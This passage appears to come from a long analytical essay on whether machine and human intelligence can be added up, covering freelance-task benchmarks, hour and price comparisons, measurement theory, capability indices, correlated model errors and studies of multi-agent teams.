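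The 41.3% score covers only some kinds of remote work, so it isn't the share of all remote work that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team, as well as back-end programming and anything else that evaluators couldn't readily inspect on a web page. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham add that the brief and files contain everything an agent needs, whereas an employee has to find out what is wanted and fit it to the rest of the business. They expect high scores to mean that people spend more of their day delegating and checking work.

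Estimates of the share of professional tasks that AI can do depend heavily on which tasks are tested. In February 2026, the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, but the best model matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's own collection of office work. GDPval covers 44 occupations, but most of its tasks involve research and writing, which suit language models far better than animation does. A third test, of work in banking, consulting and law, gave 30%.

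The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly with the time the freelancer had needed. On METR's software tasks, by contrast, agents fail more often as the jobs get longer. The models that the center tested in July failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a trained musician, but finished some illustrations in minutes that would take a person hours. This makes it easier to count machine work in hours. If success is still unrelated to project length for Fable 5.2, a model that completes 41% of the projects also completes roughly 41% of the work as measured in freelancer hours.

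### How many hours people supply

To turn a number of machine workers into a share of the total, one also needs the human side. In *The global human day*, published in 2023, William Fajzel and colleagues combined hundreds of datasets to estimate how the average person, children and pensioners included, spends 24 hours:

- 9.1 hours go to sleep and bed rest.
- 9.4 hours go to activities meant to affect people directly, such as eating, washing, learning, socialising and watching screens.
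- 3.4 hours go to changing the physical surroundings, for example by growing food, cooking, cleaning and building.
- 2.1 hours go to travel and to organising what other people do.

Work in the economy takes up about 2.6 hours of this day, spread across several of the categories. This amounts to a week of roughly 40 hours for those who have jobs.

Fajzel and colleagues sort activities by their results, so their figures don't separate mental from physical work. Few jobs are purely one or the other. The last row of the table below rests on the assumption that a third of working time is mostly mental. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers, at eight hours each, comes to 56 million hours a day.

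| Human hours counted | World total per day | 56 million machine hours as a share | Years to parity at 5x a year | Years to parity at 25x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All waking hours | 122 billion | 0.05% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Hours at work | 21 billion | 0.26% | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Mostly mental work (a third of working hours) | 7 billion | 0.8% | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The years are counted from October 2025 and assume that machines learn to do all the work in question. The starting total includes only one company's hardware, which on its own makes the years too long.

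The choice of which human hours to count changes the date of parity by at most about two years. Epoch AI's interval matters more, since its upper end is 750 times its lower end. Growth would take two years to cover that gap at 25-fold a year, and four years at fivefold. At the top of the interval, OpenAI's machines could already have supplied a third as many hours in 2025 as people spent on mental work worldwide. That is hard to believe, because the best agent that year failed 97.5% of freelance projects.

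One reason to count all waking hours is that people plan, argue, raise children and solve problems outside work, and a total for all intelligence should presumably include that. At Epoch AI's figure for thinking speed, a person awake for 14.9 hours gets through about 450,000 tokens a day, compared with the 20,000 Altman supposed. Using the higher figure would raise humanity's daily total 23-fold. It would also delay the point at which machine output overtakes humanity's in his comparison by nearly two years, if machine output grows fivefold a year.

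Seven billion hours are about 890 million eight-hour workdays. If the Remote Labor Index were a fair sample of all mental work, which it isn't, the work that AI had the skill to do in October 2025 would have equalled that of 22 million people, about three times what OpenAI alone could supply. By November 2026 this limit would have been 370 million people. It rose 16-fold in 13 months, far faster than the number of chips, and raising it didn't require new data centres.

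### An hour of work at whose price?

Hours of different kinds of work aren't worth the same, so economists usually weight each kind by its price. This works well enough when everyone pays roughly the same price for the same thing, but a machine and a person can do the same work at very different prices. According to Epoch AI, an employer might pay a software engineer $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10.

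At $75 an hour, the 56 million hours of work that OpenAI's machines could supply each day are worth $4.2 billion, or about $1.5 trillion a year. At GPT-5's list price of $10 per million tokens, the 19 trillion tokens equivalent to those hours are worth $190 million a day, or about $70 billion a year. The first total is 22 times the second. Across Epoch AI's ranges, the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 100.

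Neither set of weights is obviously right. Wages are a fair guide to the value of the first few machine hours, which replace people whom someone was willing to pay. They are a poor guide once machines supply most of the work, because no employer would keep paying $75 for what costs $5 elsewhere. They also overstate the value of work that people request only because it is cheap. List prices understate value, since many buyers would have paid far more than they were charged.

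The price advantage depends on whether one counts attempts or results. For its July tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project, or about $5 for each hour that the average project had taken a freelancer. But Fable 5 succeeded on only 15.8% of projects. If every attempt had used the full allowance, each hour of acceptable work would have cost about $33, compared with the $22 or so that the freelancers had charged. Attempts must often have used less, though a client would also have to pay someone to separate the good results from the bad. At Fable 5.2's success rate, using the full allowance would bring the cost to about $13 per hour of acceptable work.

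Mazeika and colleagues' measure, "autoflation", avoids choosing between the weights. It is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing the whole set of projects, if the client always chooses the cheapest acceptable method. For example, if two projects cost $200 and $1,000 when humans do them, and an agent can do only the first, for $10, the cost of the pair falls from $1,200 to $1,010, or by 16%. If the agent's price then drops to $1, autoflation rises only to 17%. Once machine work is cheap, lowering its price further saves little, and a large further saving would require an agent that can do the $1,000 project.

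The same data show that counting projects can mislead. In October 2025, the best agent completed six projects worth $1,720, which was 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the money. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five, but Grok's were worth $858 and Sonnet's $1,280.

The choice of weights affects the growth rate even more than the level. At fixed human wages, the value of AI research effort grows as fast as the effort itself, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate at 25-fold a year. If competition makes prices fall as fast as efficiency rises, the tenfold yearly gain in efficiency cancels out, and the value at current prices grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with computing power. Machines would then take five years to go from 10% to 90% of the total, instead of 1.4 years.

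## Whether intelligence can be added up

The argument for a jump assumes that machine and human cognition add up to a single total. Measuring minds in brain-equivalents, tokens or hours makes this look easy because it produces numbers to add, but a sum doesn't always describe anything. For example, combining two cups of water at 40°C gives two cups of water that are still at 40°C, not 80°C.

### What makes a quantity additive

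Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Norman Campbell asked what must be true of the world for measurement to work. For weight, a pan balance shows which of two objects is heavier, and placing two objects in the same pan combines them. Saying that a stone weighs 3 grams means that it balances three one-gram weights. Length works the same way, with rods placed end to end. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, call this kind of system a concatenation structure.

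*Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by David Krantz and colleagues, is the standard treatment. Its conditions for an additive quantity are roughly these:

- For any two things, either one has more of the quantity or they have the same amount, and all such comparisons are consistent.
- When someone combines several things, the grouping makes no difference.
- Adding the same thing to both sides never changes which side has more.
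- Adding anything to one side gives that side more than it had.
- Enough copies of a small thing exceed any large thing.

A quantity that meets all of these conditions has a scale on which the number for a combination is the sum of the numbers for its parts:

φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

Here a ∘ b means a and b put together, and φ(a) is the number for a. We can choose only the unit, such as grams or ounces. Physicists call such quantities extensive. Temperature isn't extensive, because the second cup of water didn't make the first any hotter.

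The psychologist S. S. Stevens approached the problem differently. A British scientific committee that included Campbell had argued for seven years over whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness, since there is no obvious way to add one sensation to another. Stevens replied in 1946 with a much looser definition, which Open Measure's *Measurement Scale (Dictionary Entry)* quotes. For him, measurement was "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Different rules give different scales:

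| Scale | What the numbers show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity only | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Order and size of differences | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | All of these, plus ratios | Kilograms |

An interval scale has an arbitrary zero, so ratios between its values are meaningless. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* gives the example of temperature. The ratio of 90°F to 45°F is 2, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 32.2° and 7.2°, a ratio of about 4.5.

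According to Diez, in *Suppes and the Mature Theory*, Campbell's tradition studied the facts that make measurement possible but ignored how different scales for the same thing relate to each other, and Stevens's did the reverse. Later theorists combined the two approaches.

A quantity can have a ratio scale and still not add up. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 300 K is twice 150 K, but two cups of water at 300 K are still at 300 K when poured together. Similarly, it might one day make sense to call one mind twice as intelligent as another, even if there were no way to add their intelligence together.

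### Putting two minds together

Minds are hard to combine in a way that works like putting two weights in a pan. One candidate is to form a team that can solve any problem at least one member can solve. Suppose that, in a set of ten problems, Anna can solve 1 to 6, Ben can solve 7 to 10, and Carla can solve 1 to 5. Anna beats Ben by six problems to four. But Anna and Carla together still solve only six, while Ben and Carla solve nine. Adding Carla to both sides reverses the order, which adding the same weight to both pans of a balance never does. Copies don't add up like weights either, because any number of Carlas can solve only the same five problems as one.

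Besides pooling their answers, members of real teams check each other's work and divide up problems, and sometimes they solve one that none of them could have solved alone. How much they gain from working together depends on the team and the problem, so a sum of individual scores still doesn't predict the result.

Giving people separate jobs works better. Two bookkeepers who each handle 40 accounts a week handle 80 together, and a third adds another 40. This roughly meets Krantz's conditions. But the total measures only the amount of bookkeeping and doesn't show whether three bookkeepers could do anything that one couldn't.

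It isn't even clear when two minds are equal. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* explains that Campbell counted two things as equal only if neither exceeded the other and anything that exceeded one also exceeded the other. He gave the example of two men, neither of whom is the other's ancestor. They still aren't equal in the order of ancestry, because they don't have all the same ancestors and descendants. An architect and a language model may be in a similar position. Each can do things that the other can't, and a more experienced architect might outdo the first architect at everything without outdoing the model.

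Intelligence could still be a quantity. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to measure some things that can't be physically combined, provided that two factors jointly produce a result in the right pattern. Narens and Luce mention loudness, which depends on a sound's intensity and frequency. Similarly, a test result depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, so very carefully chosen questions might produce a proper scale of ability. On such a scale, a certain increase in ability would have the same effect as a certain decrease in difficulty, but there would still be no way to add one test-taker to another.

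### IQ

When William Stern introduced the intelligence quotient in 1912, it was a child's mental age divided by their actual age, times 100. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a ten-year-old who performs like a normal twelve-year-old and so has an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since abandoned mental age, which never worked for adults. A modern test compares a person's result with those of a reference group and converts the person's rank into a position on a bell curve. The average is 100, and in the United States the standard deviation is usually 15.

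So two people with IQs of 100 don't have a combined IQ of 200. On that curve, only about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or more, and two average people working together are far less unusual than that.

Adding up a population's IQ scores doesn't measure its total intelligence. If the reference group were everyone alive, the world's IQs would add up to 820 billion, because the average is 100 by definition. If everyone became much better at every test overnight, psychologists would recalibrate the tests and the total would return to 820 billion. Including machines in the reference group would change people's scores without changing what anyone could do. Legg and Hutter rejected IQ-type scores for machines partly because machine performance keeps changing and some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others.

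### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure that would work for any person, animal or machine. From well-known informal definitions they took the idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they turned into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum covers every environment μ

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment is any task that a computer program could describe, in which the agent's actions bring observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, up to a maximum of 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

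Agents that prefer simple explanations score higher because of the weights. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expected such formulas everywhere would do badly in most of the environments that count heavily. The chess computer Deep Blue can only play chess, so it also scores very low, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

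The formula adds up one agent's results across environments. It can score a group only as one agent, with a single stream of observations and a single stream of actions. Legg and Hutter put no limits on an agent's inner workings, so a company would qualify, and in principle so would all people and computers together.

The members' scores don't determine the group's score, though. A million copies of a model that always choose the same action get the same score as one copy, because they act as a single agent. No agent can score higher than AIXI, a theoretical perfect agent, so two agents that each reach 60% of its score can't reach 120% together. The agent and the environment take turns, each waiting for the other, so running a model 100 times faster raises its score only if it uses the extra time to choose better actions. More copies and more speed, which the argument for a surge relies on,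 could therefore leave universal intelligence almost unchanged.

The measure is hard to use. No program can calculate K exactly, and the choice of computer on which K is defined can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a human would score and thought the score might not be especially high compared with those of some learning algorithms. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects their use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify the definition. That objection seems fair for measuring the world's total intelligence, because the definition gives the most weight to the simplest environments, whereas people mostly want more intelligence for complicated ones.

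### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, mentioned earlier, can at least be calculated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α shows how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

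The predictions depend only on the difference between C and D, so adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change them. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero, and they used the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. On that scale GPT-5 scores 2.65. The published index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values on the index are "meaningless by themselves".

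The result of adding scores depends on where the scale's zero is set. Ho and colleagues give the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 1.81, so two Sonnets would add up to 3.62, well above GPT-5's 2.65. If zero were instead set at GPT-4, which scores 1.60, Sonnet would score 0.21 and GPT-5 would score 1.05, so it would take five Sonnets to equal one GPT-5. Both scales fit the test results equally well.

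Differences between scores are better justified, but they also have problems. According to Epoch AI's FAQ, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, replies that the supposedly equal steps come from the shape of the curve that Epoch AI assumes. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, fits the data about as well. Lewis thinks this makes little difference to the overall picture. Replacing the index with a simple ranking of models gives almost the same picture, with a correlation of about 0.97.

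Lewis is more concerned that the benchmarks change along with the models. By his rough count, those released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many also test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which probably suit the newer models. The index's faster growth since 2024 may therefore come partly from the change in benchmarks. Lewis suspects that time horizons have a similar flaw, because METR's shortest tasks come from a different collection, which may separate models less sharply than the longer tasks do. He calls his evidence about the index far from conclusive, but if he is right, the two measures don't independently confirm that AI progress sped up.

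### Time horizons

Time horizons can't be meaningfully added, even though they have a true zero and a familiar unit, because each one is a limit on what a system can do. In the same way, two high jumpers who can each clear two metres can't clear four together.

Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. The horizons of three copies of Opus 4.5 add up to 879 minutes, but the copies wouldn't necessarily outdo Opus 4.6 on long tasks. Their joint horizon is still 293 minutes if they all fail at the same tasks, and it is longer if they fail at different tasks and someone can tell which attempt has succeeded. How much longer depends on how much their failures overlap and how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

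Lewis points out that equal increases in minutes probably aren't equal increases in ability either. If they were, going from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. The length of a "two-hour task" also depends on who does it. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as hired programmers on some tasks from METR's codebase.

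Taking logarithms would make the steps between models look more reasonable, but it would also remove the natural zero. The logarithm of one minute is zero only when time is measured in minutes. If time were measured in seconds or hours, the zero would fall at one second or one hour instead.

### Adding up brains

Brain mass, neurons and FLOP/s can be added up, but their sum may not measure intelligence. Looking at other animals is one way to check.

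Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that all living humans weigh 394 million tonnes, out of 1,080 million for all mammals. Bar-On and colleagues had estimated the mass of other groups of animals in 2018. Combining such figures with typical brain sizes gives these rough totals:

| Animals | Brain mass, million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Humans | 11 |
| Fish | 11 |
| Livestock, pets and other domestic mammals | 0.87 |
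| Birds, wild and domestic | 0.13 |
| Wild mammals, on land and at sea | 0.11 |

Brain mass doesn't work well as a measure of intelligence. Humans have about 92% of the brain mass of all mammals, which seems to support the measure, but including fish reduces the human share to about half. The figure for fish is especially uncertain, but few people would say that fish have half of the world's intelligence. Comparing individuals doesn't work well either, since a sperm whale's brain weighs 7.8 kg, more than five times as much as a person's.

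Counting neurons makes the human share much smaller. The 8.2 billion people on Earth, at 10^11 neurons each, have about 8 × 10^20 in total. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are 20 quadrillion ants. If an ant has between 100,000 and 250,000 neurons, all ants together have about two to six times as many neurons as all people.

Roundworms have far more neurons in total than humans do. Van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world's topsoil contains 4.4 × 10^20 roundworms. The best-studied species has 302 neurons. If every worm had that many, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^23, or 160 times the human total.

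The human population has grown from a few million to 8.2 billion since farming began. By this count, that growth raised the number of neurons on Earth by less than 1%, if the number of worms has stayed about the same. But the range of problems that minds on Earth can solve grew enormously over the same period.

It seems right that worm neurons shouldn't count, or should count for much less, because they don't form a mind capable of reasoning. But this means judging neurons by what they can do together, and the reason for counting them was to avoid measuring that. The brain-equivalents calculated earlier have the same weakness, because they leave out the software.

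### One ability or many

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence is a single thing that can be added up. In his June 2011 blog post "The Betterness Explosion", he imagines someone who discovers the basics of a theory of "betterness", uses it to improve their health, wealth and work habits, then improves the theory itself, and soon rules the world. The story is silly because "betterness" covers countless separate things, and no single discovery improves them all. Hanson thinks people use "intelligence" in much the same way, to mean being mentally better. An intelligent person, company or machine has many useful abilities. Making it broadly smarter means improving many of them, and there is usually no quick way to do that.

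Hanson was arguing against the idea that one machine could rapidly improve itself and take over the world, but his point also creates a problem for any total of the world's intelligence. If intelligence is a bundle of abilities, the total depends on how much weight each ability gets, for example how many pages of translation are worth one mathematical proof. Hanson has since defined intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Such an average doesn't automatically rise with the number of minds.

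The main reply is that abilities tend to be correlated. The article *general intelligence* describes how the psychologist Charles Spearman inferred a common factor, now called g, from people's performance on many cognitive tests. Someone who does well on one test tends to do well on the others, even when the tests measure things as different as reaction time and general knowledge. Lewis reports the same pattern across AI benchmarks.

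Ho and colleagues could predict much of a model's benchmark performance from a single number. Their equation explained on average 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 recorded scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Hanson allows for something similar in people, since a person dulled by a drug gets better at many things at once when the drug wears off. Better training may likewise improve a model at many tasks at once.

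Scott Alexander gives a more general defence in his Astral Codex Ten post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He argues that claims about an intelligence explosion only need intelligence to exist "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist", and that comparisons among humans and animals show that it does.

These replies make it reasonable to say that one model is generally more capable than another, but they don't show how to add the models' capabilities together. Height is a useful summary of body size because people with long arms tend to have long legs too, but two people of average height are not equivalent to one person twice as tall.

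It is also unclear whether people and machines share the same general factor. Even among AI models, a general factor doesn't predict every result. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and several did worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the images. Lewis thinks that the general factors for humans and language models are only weakly correlated, which would explain why AI systems seem brilliant at some things and poor at others. He suggests that people would seem similarly uneven to a bat scientist, who would find their vision astonishing and their biosonar atrocious.

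### Two workable definitions

One total that makes sense is how well all people and machines together perform on a stated list of problems within a stated time. It requires no theory of intelligence. It also covers every route to improvement that Bostrom distinguished, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises as faster thinking, larger or better organised groups, and thinking whose quality people can't match in practice.

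This total usually has no unique division between people and machines. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, people alone could solve 60, machines alone could solve 50, and both together could solve 85:

| Method of division | Credit to people | Credit to machines | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count people first | 60 | 25 | 29% |
| Count machines first | 35 | 50 | 59% |
| Average the two | 47.5 | 37.5 | 44% |

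On these invented figures, Altman's prediction that most intellectual capacity will be inside data centres would be true if we counted machines first and false if we counted people first. Game theorists often average the two orders, but this is only a convention.

The total also depends on which problems are chosen. If they are easy, people may already score close to 100, so machines could add almost nothing, however capable they became. If nobody has solved any of them, the total starts at zero and rises only when a person or machine solves one.

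The other workable total is the human labour needed to match what people and machines produce. This is the idea behind the human-equivalent workers counted earlier, and it resembles Campbell's pan balance, with machine output in one pan and hours of human work in the other. If matching one batch of translations takes 1,000 hours and matching another takes 2,000, matching both takes about 3,000. The total depends on whose hours are counted, since an expert may need a tenth of the time a newcomer does.

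The balance works only if enough human labour can match any machine output, which is Krantz's condition about copies of a small thing. Some machine output doesn't meet this condition. Lewis notes that the best chess engines would never lose to a human player, even over thousands of games, so hiring more players of ordinary strength wouldn't match them. He also asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. If no amount of time would have been enough, the discovery can't be measured in labour, although a list of problems could still record that someone had made it.

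## What many minds achieve together

If total intelligence means how well all people and machines do on a stated list of problems, its growth depends on what each extra mind lets the group solve. On some problems a thousand extra minds add nearly a thousand times as much as one, and on others they add nothing.

### Many tries at one problem

Suppose that n minds each try a problem separately, and each has a probability p of solving it. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

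1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try independently has a 5% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten tries, 92% with 50 and 99.4% with 100. The second try adds almost 5 percentage points, but the hundredth adds only 0.03. On a harder problem, where each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance of success is 1% with a hundred tries and 63% with 10,000, so extra minds remain useful for much longer, though they don't help if each try has no chance of success.

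A model's average success rate on one try doesn't determine how many problems it would solve in many tries. A model that solves 5% of a set of problems on one try might have a 5% chance at every problem, or a 10% chance at half of them and no chance at the rest. After 100 tries at each problem, it would solve about 99% of them in the first case and only 50% in the second.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) measured how much repeated tries help a model on a test made from real software faults. An open model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one try each. With 250 tries at each, it fixed 56% of them at least once. If every try at every fault had had a 15.9% chance of working, 250 tries would have fixed practically all of them, so the model's chance on many of the faults must have been far lower.

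The formula also counts a success whenever at least one attempt is right, but someone still has to find the right one. That is easy when a computer can run a program against tests, but elsewhere it can be the hardest part. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is right, and that a checker passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones pass, so only about one in eleven passed answers is right. Making more attempts doesn't improve those odds. Brown and colleagues found something similar when they had no automatic checker, as the usual ways of picking an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

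### Votes and shared mistakes

A majority vote is the simplest way to pick an answer without a checker. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters make their mistakes independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right in a bigger group. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 65% of the time, among eleven 75%, and among 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

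Copies of one model don't make their mistakes independently. Imagine a model that answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly on average. On half of the questions, each copy has a 90% chance of being right. The other half contain some misleading detail, and there each copy has a 30% chance. A vote among 101 copies gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong. It scores 50%, which is worse than a single copy. With a reliable checker, the same 101 copies would get almost everything right. (Voting does better on open questions, where wrong answers may be so scattered that the right one wins with 30% of the votes.)

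For estimates of a quantity, such as next year's sales, the loss has a simple formula. If the errors of any two minds have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n estimates is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table shows the result for three correlations.

| Correlation between errors | 10 minds are worth | 1,000 minds | 1 million minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
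| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

People's errors are correlated too, since colleagues read the same reports and went to similar schools. But if the correlation were 0.1 for people and 0.5 for copies of a model, ten people would be more accurate together than a million copies that were individually just as accurate. These correlations are invented. The limit also applies only when everyone judges the same question. When copies work on different questions, their output still adds up, as it does for bookkeepers.

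Using different models helps less than one might hope. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at how 37 language models answered more than 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. There were 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong. If their errors had been independent, there would probably have been no such questions, even if each model had missed three quarters of the exam. All 37 picked the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 of them did on six others. The answer key may be wrong where the models agree that closely, but errors in the key are unlikely to explain most of the 160.

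*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models in pairs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though there was no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes. If that still holds, taking a vote among models helps less as they improve, because they make fewer mistakes and share more of the ones they still make.

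A newer measure accounts for the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) pairs each of five answers from one model with each of five from another, giving 25 pairs per question. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it counts those in which both models gave the same wrong answer. According to the paper, an estimate of how differently two models produce their answers helps predict this number.

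Developers can also make copies disagree usefully by giving them different information. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how Cursor, which makes programming software, had agents review each other's code. One reviewer was given everything the programming agent had done, another only the result, and a third only the existing code. None of them caught every mistake, but together they were more reliable.

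### Groups of people

Besides voting, human groups work on tasks together, and some do so much better than others. In a 2010 study in *Science*, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the team called collective intelligence, accounted for a little over 40% of the variation in groups' scores, much as g does for individuals.

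This factor had surprisingly little to do with the members' own intelligence. Its correlation was 0.15 with their average intelligence score and 0.19 with the highest score in the group. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when no one dominated the conversation.

Other researchers dispute this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people in 2017 and found that individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with an analysis of 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They again found a general factor, and reported that how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did.

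The dispute bears on whether total intelligence could jump. If the members' own ability explains nearly everything, groups of AI agents will improve about as fast as the underlying models. If organisation matters more, someone could find a much better way to organise agents and apply it to millions of copies within days. But the studies don't settle how much there is to gain, because they compare small groups with each other, and the argument for a surge depends on how much more a group achieves as it grows.

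### One agent or several

Experiments on AI agents can control much more than experiments on people. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, each time comparing a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their answers together, without a vote or a check.
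- In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out parts of the job and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, agents debate as equals.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the others can also talk to each other.

The table gives average success rates.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
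| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

On average across all results, using a team of agents lowered performance by 0.3%. The large gain in finance came from work that divides naturally. One agent could study the regulations and the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A team might have one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, but a single agent could see both at once.

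These results are weaker evidence about adding minds than they seem. Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total token budget as the single agent, so each member of a bigger team had fewer tokens to think with. That is a good test of how to use a fixed amount of computation, but the argument for a surge assumes that extra copies come with extra chips. The budgets were also tiny, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial, while the agents in the professional tests described earlier wrote about 100,000 to 400,000 tokens for each task they passed. The independent teams, which came last on five of the six tasks, had no way to pick out a good answer, so their results don't show what repeated tries can achieve with a checker.

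Kim and colleagues also concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks don't fit this rule, since a single agent already managed 63% and a team still did slightly better. The statistical support for the rule is also weaker than it first looks. The term that would show teams adding less when a single agent already does well was no longer significant after allowing for there being only six sets of tasks. The single agent's success rate itself remained significant, but this mostly means that tasks that are easy for a single agent are easy for teams too.

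The evidence that coordination adds work is clearer. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns grow roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team about triples its turns. In separate trials with up to nine agents, one of Google's weaker models did best in teams of seven, while a stronger one did best in smaller teams.

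*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit when teams of agents built applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book about why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Tokens used per agent fell as the team grew, reached a minimum at around eight agents, and then rose again. This finding is about token use rather than success, so a larger team might still have been worth the money to someone who needed the application quickly.

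Teams can also save money by mixing strong and weak models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that when Claude Fable 5 planned the work and a cheaper model carried it out, the pair achieved 96% of Fable 5's own score on a web research test at 46% of the cost. A company could therefore get about twice as much research done for the same money. But mixing doesn't reliably make teams more capable. In a small trial by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams of mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model.

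### Proofs written by teams of agents

The most impressive results so far come from teams much larger than the ones in these experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995 in 129 pages. The new proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents worked on it for 11 days, writing about six billion tokens and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Humans contributed to the mathematics only by occasionally telling the agents what to do next.

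The agents made some progress in their early attempts, but these failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The solution was a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, explains that it keeps all the statements in a single tree linked by proofs. An agent could look up which statements still needed a proof and start on one without asking anyone. The model itself didn't have to become cleverer, which somewhat supports the view that organisation matters.

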